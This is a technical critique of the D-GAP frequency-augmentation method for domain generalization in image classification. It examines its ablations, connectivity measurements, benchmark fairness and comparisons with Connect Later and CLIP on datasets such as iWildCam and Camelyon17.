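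$$(1-\lambda_1\lambda_2)\;\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\left[(1-D')A_1+D'A_2\right]e^{\,iP_1}\right),\qquad D'=\frac{1-\lambda_2}{1-\lambda_1\lambda_2}\,D.$$

With both weights at 0.4, $D'$ is 71% of D-GAP's original mixing weight $D$, so a frequency with an original weight of 0.88 is mixed at 0.63. The ablation has no version that weakens amplitude mixing without adding the partner's pixels, so it can't show whether those pixels helped. The original amplitude mixing may simply have been too strong.

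Mixing in the partner's pixels could help because it changes phase as well as amplitude. Suppose we mix an image of an animal with a tree on its left, [2, 4, 0, 0], with an empty frame that has a tree elsewhere, [0, 0, 0, 2]. An even pixel mix gives [1, 2, 0, 1]. The old tree fades and the new one appears where it stood in the partner, which amplitude mixing can't do reliably. Copy-paste would give [0, 4, 0, 2], with the animal at full strength. Pixel mixing with an empty frame is a crude version of copy-paste that needs no mask but also fades the animal.

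### The gain on new camera traps

D-GAP's 5.6-point gain on iWildCam is harder to explain than its gain on Galaxy10, since amplitude mixing handles background layout poorly. The classifier may have improved in general, because its score on familiar cameras rose by almost as much, 5.5 points. It may also have come to depend less on the background, which can help on familiar cameras too. Qu and Xie fine-tuned the same kind of pretrained network with copy-paste, which changes only the background, and gained 5.3 points on familiar cameras and 5.7 on new ones.

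Part of the shift may also be unrelated to background. Qu and Xie list resolution and angle among the differences between the cameras, and amplitude mixing imitates differences in resolution well. The mixing may also make background texture less reliable as evidence, even where it leaves the trees in place. Or the network may benefit from more varied training images, as seemed to happen in Xu and colleagues' PACS experiment, where random amplitude noise worked about as well as real partner spectra. The small differences between D-GAP's masks are compatible with this last explanation.

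Researchers could use the existing animal masks to mix amplitudes only in the background, only in the animal, or in the whole picture, and compare the gains. If mixing the background alone gave most of the improvement, amplitude mixing would be helping partly in the same way as copy-paste, by varying the background.

### Connectivity

D-GAP offers a separate explanation based on connectivity, which measures how easily images from two groups are confused. Each group contains images of one class from one domain, such as clock photographs or butterfly sketches. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure to explain contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabeled images to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and copies of different images differently.

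One theory of pretraining uses four measures of connectivity, or how easily two images are confused. $\rho$ applies to images with the same class and domain, $\alpha$ to the same class in different domains, $\beta$ to different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ to images that differ in both. Pretraining should help on a new domain if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$. For instance, clock photographs should be easier to confuse with clock sketches or butterfly photographs than with butterfly sketches.

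A small example shows why. With two classes and two domains, a network can distinguish the groups using three patterns:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ |
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
| Crossed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | $\rho-\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ |

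If the network has room for only two of these patterns, contrastive pretraining keeps the two strongest. The class pattern is stronger than the crossed one by $2(\alpha-\gamma)$, and the domain pattern is stronger than the crossed one by $2(\beta-\gamma)$. When both differences are positive, the network drops the crossed pattern. A classifier then trained on labeled sketches can use the class pattern, which also works for photographs. If instead $\alpha<\gamma<\beta$, the network drops the class pattern. The crossed pattern still separates clock sketches from butterfly sketches, but it has the opposite sign in photographs, so the classifier gets every photograph wrong.

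To estimate connectivity, Shen and colleagues train a classifier to tell two groups apart and use its error rate on test images. They did this for 12 pairs of domains in DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs and sketches, and fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy}\approx(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}\,(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$$

to the improvement over the worst training domain for each test domain. It explained 78% of the variation for one contrastive method. They also tested the theory by changing the pretraining data. When they kept only images that a classifier could confidently assign to one domain, accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

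But the formula explained an average of only 21% of the variation for methods without contrastive pretraining. D-GAP acts during fine-tuning on labeled images, after any such pretraining, so the theory doesn't directly apply to it.

### Measurements on tissue and camera traps

Wang and colleagues estimated connectivity for several augmentations using a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. On iWildCam they used 15 randomly chosen class-and-domain pairs.

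| Dataset and augmentation | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\alpha/\gamma$ | $\beta/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, none | 0.015 | 0.189 | 0.002 | 7.50 | 94.5 |
| Camelyon17, RandAugment | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Camelyon17, stain jitter | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.004 | 7.25 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17, Frequency-Pixel Connect | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 40.0 | 24.3 |
| iWildCam, none | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
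| iWildCam, RandAugment | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam, copy-paste | 0.254 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 4.03 | 0.49 |
| iWildCam, Frequency-Pixel Connect | 0.212 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 4.16 | 0.59 |

On iWildCam, $\alpha/\gamma$ roughly follows the scores on new cameras. It is lowest without augmentation, higher with RandAugment, and highest with copy-paste and Frequency-Pixel Connect, whose scores are almost the same.

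On Camelyon17, the measure doesn't predict which augmentations help. Stain jitter has lower values of both ratios than no augmentation, yet it raised accuracy at the new hospital by 25 points when Gao and colleagues trained a network from random weights. In Qu and Xie's experiments with a pretrained network, stain jitter raised accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. RandAugment has by far the lowest ratios, but it also improved accuracy over no augmentation when the network was trained from scratch.

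The tiny denominators may be part of the problem. A $\gamma$ of 0.002 means two errors in a thousand images, so one error more or fewer changes the ratio greatly. Because of rounding, the true $\alpha/\gamma$ could be anywhere from about 6 to 10 without augmentation and from about 6.3 to 8.4 with stain jitter, so we can't tell which is higher. But rounding can't explain the fall in $\beta/\gamma$ from 94.5 to 29.0.

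A more basic problem is that a lower $\beta$ counts as harmful in Shen's formula when $\gamma$ stays the same, yet on this dataset $\beta$ is the error rate of a classifier that separates tumor from normal tissue at a single hospital. Stain jitter lowered that error from 18.9% to 11.6%, and Frequency-Pixel Connect lowered it to 7.3%, so both improved performance on the task the network has to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method's moderate $\beta/\gamma$ reflects slight damage to features useful for the class, but the fall in $\beta$ suggests the opposite.

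The fitted formula also gives absurd values for Camelyon17. It predicts that stain jitter would be about 40 times worse than no augmentation and Frequency-Pixel Connect more than a billion times better. The average ratios in DomainNet were only about 1.1 and 1.3, so they don't support applying the formula's large exponents to a ratio of 40. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the formula in the D-GAP paper as consistent with their results.

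Connectivity values also depend on how researchers prepare the images before training the classifier. Qu and Xie used generic pretraining augmentations and estimated $\gamma$ on Camelyon17 at 0.152, 76 times the table's value of 0.002. Their $\alpha/\gamma$ was 1.05, close to the RandAugment row. On iWildCam, the D-GAP paper repeats the Frequency-Pixel Connect values as results for its own method. Those values come from random mixing, so they provide no evidence about D-GAP's gradient guidance.

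## Do the gains hold under fair comparison and with large pretrained models?

D-GAP's gains only partly hold up. On new camera traps, it does about as well as copy-paste and needs no masks. But its largest leads over generic methods come from comparisons where the methods differ in more than the augmentation, such as in access to unlabeled test images or in having a better starting network. Large pretrained models still gain from augmentations designed for a dataset, but less than small networks do.

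### The reported leads

Wang and colleagues compared D-GAP with generic augmentations and invariance methods on seven datasets. The table shows the best of these alternatives for each dataset, with macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and accuracy for the rest. Su and colleagues' transfer-learning method was run together with DeepCORAL.

| Test set | Best rival | Rival's score | D-GAP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
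| iWildCam | FACT | 34.7 | 36.8 | 2.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Semantic-aware mixup | 92.2 | 96.4 | 4.2 |
| BirdCalls | FACT | 35.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| Galaxy10 | Semantic-aware mixup | 74.1 | 83.4 | 9.3 |
| PACS | FACT | 87.88 | 89.03 | 1.15 |
| Digits-DG | Su and colleagues | 82.6 | 84.5 | 1.9 |
| Office-Home | Su and colleagues | 67.71 | 70.22 | 2.51 |

The paper's headline figures are the averages of these leads, 5.3 points on the first four datasets and 1.8 on the last three. Galaxy10 accounts for almost half of the first average, which would be 4.0 points without it.

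### Access to the test images

The D-GAP paper calls the second image in each mixture, the partner, a source image in one place and a target-domain image in another. Among the four real-world datasets, only Galaxy10 used partners from the test set. For PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, the appendix says only that the partner "can be selected from the held-out target domain during training".

If D-GAP did use such partners, its lead over FACT on these three datasets is that of a domain adaptation method over a domain generalization method. In the PACS test on sketches, for example, FACT could take amplitudes only from photographs, paintings and cartoons, while D-GAP could have taken them from the test sketches.

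The Office-Home scores give some reason to suspect that this mattered:

| Training | Art | Clip art | Product | Real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.88 | 52.72 | 73.50 | 74.80 |
| FACT | 60.34 | 54.85 | 74.48 | 76.55 |
| D-GAP | 64.82 | 55.21 | 77.76 | 83.08 |

D-GAP leads FACT by 6.5 points on real-world photographs but by only 0.4 on clip art. None of the earlier methods that Xu and colleagues list scored above 77.0% on the photographs, so D-GAP's 83% is a surprisingly large gain for a change in how amplitudes are mixed. Using test images as mixing partners may explain the gain, or something else about the training may have differed. Running D-GAP with partners from the training domains only would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

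Semantic-aware mixup's score of 74.1% on Galaxy10 is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how the group adapted the method. The method uses the labels and domains of both images to decide what to mix. Only one telescope's images are labeled, so every labeled pair comes from the same domain, and the method would mix phases but never amplitudes. Adding images from the other telescope would allow amplitude mixing, but those images lack the labels the method needs.

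### Which network did the PACS test use?

Wang and colleagues say they used a ResNet-18 on PACS, but their baseline scores for every style are identical to those Xu and colleagues published for the larger ResNet-50. The 97.6% on photographs and 76.8% on sketches therefore belong to a ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 baseline in the same table averages only 79.94%.

| Network | Baseline | FACT, as first published | D-GAP |
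|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.94 | 84.51 | 89.03 if it used this network |
| ResNet-50 | 84.08 | 88.15 | 89.03 if it used this network |

D-GAP's lead over FACT on PACS is 4.5 points if its 89.03% came from a ResNet-18, but only 0.9 if it came from a ResNet-50. Some indirect evidence points to the ResNet-18. When the D-GAP group ran Su and colleagues' method, it averaged 81.75%, which would be worse than ordinary training with a ResNet-50 but modestly better with a ResNet-18. If D-GAP did use a ResNet-18, its result would be remarkable, since it would beat the ResNet-50 version of FACT with a much smaller network. The use of test images would also become a more likely explanation for the score, because no other ResNet-18 in Xu and colleagues' table scored above 85.2%.

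### Copied scores and missing error bars

Wang and colleagues copied the FACT and semantic-aware mixup scores on these three datasets from Xu and Tian because their own reruns gave slightly lower numbers, a choice that favors the competing methods. However, they list a PACS average of 87.27% for semantic-aware mixup, while Xu and Tian report 88.55%. Most of the difference is on paintings (85.25% against 88.85%). The lower figures may come from another version of the paper. With the higher average, D-GAP's lead over semantic-aware mixup would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.5.

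The appendix gives standard deviations over five runs for D-GAP but not for the copied rows, although Xu and Tian report them for their own method. If we combine the two sets and treat the four styles as independent, the standard error of the half-point difference is about 0.16 points, so the difference is probably not due to random seeds. But variation between seeds is a small part of the uncertainty here, because it doesn't reflect a change of network or access to the test images.

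The component tests on the four real-world datasets have no error bars, but they include a useful check on the Camelyon17 comparison. In their earlier paper on Frequency-Pixel Connect, Wang and colleagues tried random amplitude mixing without pixel mixing, which is close to FACT without its teacher network. This version scored 95.3% at the new hospital, while FACT scored at most 92.2% in the D-GAP paper, the best result there of any generic augmentation. But on iWildCam and BirdCalls, this version scored 34.2 and 35.1, practically the same as FACT's 34.7 and 35.1.

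Adding a teacher helped amplitude mixing on PACS, so it seems unlikely to explain why amplitude mixing scored three points lower on Camelyon17. A difference in pretraining, tuning or mixing strength seems more likely. If we take 95.3% as the baseline, D-GAP's lead on Camelyon17 falls from 4.2 points to 1.1.

### Choosing among trained models

Every method has settings to tune, such as the learning rate and how strongly to mix, and it also matters when training stops. Someone has to choose among the resulting models before knowing how they will do on a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced a common testing program called DomainBed. They compared three rules for choosing a model:

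- Use held-back images from the training domains.
- Leave out one training domain at a time and use it to choose the settings.
- Use labeled images from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have.

They argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without such a rule. When they gave every method the same network and tuning effort, plain training on the combined domains did about as well as methods designed for new domains. Gao and colleagues later found similarly that the invariance methods DeepCORAL and IRM did no better than plain training on iWildCam when each method had ten tuning runs.

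The rule for choosing a method's settings can easily produce a lead of a point or two. Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, but their measured test accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the setting with the highest test accuracy will then overstate the method's accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. A rival with only one setting does not benefit from this bias. Choosing the setting on separate images, with random errors unrelated to those of the test, avoids it.

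The tables in the FACT paper show that published rankings can change when a method is rerun. RSC, which uses gradients to drop the features a network relies on most, had a published PACS average of 85.15% with a ResNet-18, better than FACT's 84.51%. When Xu and colleagues ran its code with the same settings, it reached only 82.40%. That put RSC below FACT, and the drop was larger than most of the leads in this literature. With a ResNet-50, RSC fell from 87.83% to 85.20%. Xu and colleagues suspected a difference in hardware. They also marked another method, MASF, as having chosen its models on the test images, yet it still scored below the plain ResNet-50 baseline. On Office-Home, four of the seven earlier methods in their table scored below plain training.

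D-GAP's own tuning was reasonable on iWildCam and Camelyon17. Wang and colleagues tried ten settings and kept the one that did best on validation domains separate from both the training and test domains. Galaxy10 has no third telescope to validate on. The group writes in the appendix that it validated on the training telescope, but also that it selected a checkpoint by its "OOD validation performance". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the group used some labeled images from the test telescope to make the selection.

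Each competing method on Galaxy10 had one listed setting. For its own method, the D-GAP paper charts OOD performance on Galaxy10 and BirdCalls for different window sizes and mixing weights, then recommends values from the range that worked best. If those charts show test scores, choosing values this way gave D-GAP a small unfair advantage. The effect is probably limited, since the paper reports that most moderate settings still beat the competing methods.

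### Newer networks

Wang and colleagues repeated the three style and digit tests with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer. The table gives average accuracy in percent. AGST is a method for transferring a classifier between domains.

| Training | PACS, ConvNeXt | PACS, ViT | Digits-DG, ConvNeXt | Digits-DG, ViT | Office-Home, ConvNeXt | Office-Home, ViT |
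|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-aware mixup | 85.3 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 73.7 | 63.8 |
| Su and colleagues | 87.9 | 75.3 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| AGST | 87.4 | 79.0 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| D-GAP | 88.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 66.0 |

D-GAP came first in all six columns, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one architecture. D-GAP also kept the best OOD accuracy on Galaxy10 with both networks.

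However, the table has no row for plain training, so we can't tell how much any of these methods helped the newer networks. It also leaves out FACT and has no error bars. The transformer's results are also unexpectedly low. With D-GAP it scored 66.0% on Office-Home, compared with 70.2% for the supposed ResNet-18, so the group may not have trained it well. Neither network is large by current standards, and the paper leaves combining D-GAP with foundation models to future work.

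### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

For the four real-world datasets, D-GAP starts from a pretrained network and trains it in two stages. The first, linear probing, keeps the existing layers fixed and trains only a new final layer to predict the classes. The second, fine-tuning, trains all the layers together. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, linear probing lasts 10 passes through the training images and fine-tuning lasts 20, and D-GAP introduces its altered images during fine-tuning. Ananya Kumar and colleagues had recommended linear probing before fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

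A small example shows what the first stage protects. Suppose that two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, describe an image and the right answer is $x_1+x_2$. A pretrained network computes

$$\text{output}=v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),$$

where pretraining has already found the ideal weights $w_1=w_2=1$, and $v$ is the new final layer. In the training domains, $x_2$ happens to be zero in every image. In new domains it isn't.

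If we fine-tune everything at once from $v=0$, training changes $v$ and $w_1$ until their product is 1. It never changes $w_2$, because $x_2$ is always zero. Each small step changes $v$ in proportion to $w_1$ and $w_1$ in proportion to $v$, so $w_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Solving the two equations gives:

| Training | $v$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | $x_1+0.79x_2$ |
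| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1+x_2$ |

Both networks fit the training domains perfectly, but fine-tuning alone made predictions on new domains worse because it adjusted $w_1$ to suit a poor final layer and left $w_2$ unchanged. Linear probing first learns $v=1$, which leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct.

The procedure preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but it can't identify spurious features. If a fallen log and savanna always appear together in the training photographs, linear probing will give weight to the log as well, so augmentation could still help in the second stage.

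### How much of the Camelyon17 gain is pretraining?

The Camelyon17 network that scored 91.4% without special augmentation was pretrained with SwAV, which teaches a network to put altered copies of an image into the same group without using labels. D-GAP adds only 5.0 points to that score, bringing it to 96.4%. Gao and colleagues' network started from random weights and scored 65.2%, so most of the 31-point difference between it and D-GAP has nothing to do with frequencies.

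Some published comparisons mix networks trained from random weights with pretrained ones. Wang and colleagues' Frequency-Pixel Connect paper lists RandAugment at 75.5% on Camelyon17, and plain linear probing and fine-tuning at 91.4%. The RandAugment score is almost the same as the 75.3% that Gao and colleagues got from random weights. The 16-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of RandAugment. Measuring that effect would require training the pretrained network with RandAugment too.

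The pretraining may also have used images from the test hospital. Wang and colleagues describe pretraining on unlabeled images from both the training and test domains, and both of their papers use a version of Camelyon17 that includes unlabeled patches. If some of those patches came from the test hospital, the network learned something about its stain and scanner before receiving any labels. This would help explain why the pretrained network lost less than a point there. The result would also be weaker evidence about performance at hospitals that nobody has collected images from.

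### Connect Later

Qu and Xie's Connect Later combines this pretraining with augmentations designed for each dataset:

1. Pretrain on unlabeled images from the training and test domains, using generic augmentations.
2. Train a new final layer by linear probing.
3. Fine-tune the whole network with a designed augmentation, such as copy-paste or stain jitter.

Pretraining may not make images of the same class from different domains similar enough for a classifier to transfer. Connect Later gets its name from using the designed augmentation to supply the missing connections at a later stage. Wang and colleagues report that Qu and Xie also tried the designed augmentations with self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on unlabeled images. This did worse than Connect Later, which suggests that the pretrained features contribute something the augmentation alone can't.

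Connect Later is a better comparison for D-GAP than most generic methods because it starts from the same kind of pretrained network. Wang and colleagues also plot a Connect Later result for BirdCalls and report that D-GAP did better, but their text doesn't give Connect Later's score. The table therefore uses Gao and colleagues' BirdCalls result for the designed augmentation without Connect Later, alongside the baseline from the same paper.

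| Test set | Baseline, then designed augmentation | Gain | Baseline, then D-GAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.2, then 36.9 | 5.7 | 31.2, then 36.8 | 5.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.4, then 94.9 | 3.5 | 91.4, then 96.4 | 5.0 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8, then 37.8 | 10.0 | 30.1, then 40.7 | 10.6 |

On iWildCam, D-GAP and Connect Later have practically equal scores, with Connect Later a tenth of a point higher, although Wang and colleagues say that D-GAP outperforms it. D-GAP has a clear lead on Camelyon17. On BirdCalls it scored 2.9 points higher than the designed augmentation, but most of that difference was already present in the baselines.

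D-GAP did about as well as copy-paste on iWildCam and BirdCalls without the masks and boxes that copy-paste requires, which may matter more to a user than D-GAP's lead over generic methods. Gradient guidance may not be the reason, though, since Frequency-Pixel Connect did almost as well as D-GAP on iWildCam and Camelyon17.

### CLIP and other large models

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 with their designed augmentations. The next table compares it with two smaller networks, DenseNet-121 on new hospitals (Camelyon17) and ResNet-50 on new cameras (iWildCam). Of the smaller networks, only their DenseNet started from random weights.

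| Network | Camelyon17, plain | With stain jitter | iWildCam, plain | With copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, Gao and colleagues | 65.2 | 90.5 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| Small networks, Connect Later | 91.4 | 94.9 | 31.2 | 36.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 43.5 | 45.5 |

Stain jitter's gain on Camelyon17 shrinks from 25.3 points to 3.5 and then to 1.1 as the starting network improves. Part of the decline is unavoidable, since a classifier at 96% accuracy can gain at most 4 points. But the share of errors that stain jitter removes also falls, from 73% to 41% and then 28%. On iWildCam, where there is plenty of room for improvement, copy-paste added 6.3 points to the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and only 2.0 to CLIP.

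The gains for CLIP are probably real. Over five runs, the standard errors on iWildCam were 0.7 without copy-paste and 0.3 with it, so the 2-point gain is about two and a half times its standard error. The Camelyon17 gain is more certain, with standard errors of 0.2 without stain jitter and less than 0.05 with it. Stain jitter helped only at the new hospital, as CLIP's accuracy at the familiar ones barely changed (99.5% without it and 99.4% with it).

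On camera traps, changing the network helped much more than changing the augmentation. Plain CLIP scored 13 points higher than the plain ResNet-50 and almost 7 higher than the ResNet-50 with D-GAP. On Camelyon17, however, the small DenseNet with D-GAP outscored plain CLIP, 96.4% to 96.0%. Augmentation may therefore be a good alternative where a large model is too slow or expensive, provided suitable pretraining is available.

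Large models haven't solved the problem of new domains. CLIP with copy-paste still scored 11 points lower on new cameras than on familiar ones. The pathology foundation models described earlier were also still sensitive to differences between laboratories and scanners.

Amplitude mixing may not help these models. Designed augmentations use information that a large model may lack, such as which animals live at which cameras. Amplitude mixing mostly discourages reliance on contrast, color and texture, and a model pretrained on very varied images may already tolerate changes in these. In Saito and Hotta's experiment, FACT slightly lowered the score of a model built on DINOv2, but the task was segmentation, so the result may not hold for classification.

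A fair test would fine-tune one large model, such as CLIP or a pathology foundation model, in four ways: with no special augmentation, the designed augmentation, random amplitude mixing, or D-GAP. Each version would need the same unlabeled images, number of tuning runs and rule for choosing a model. On iWildCam, CLIP's 2-point gain from copy-paste would be a sensible benchmark, since D-GAP and copy-paste performed almost equally well on the smaller network.
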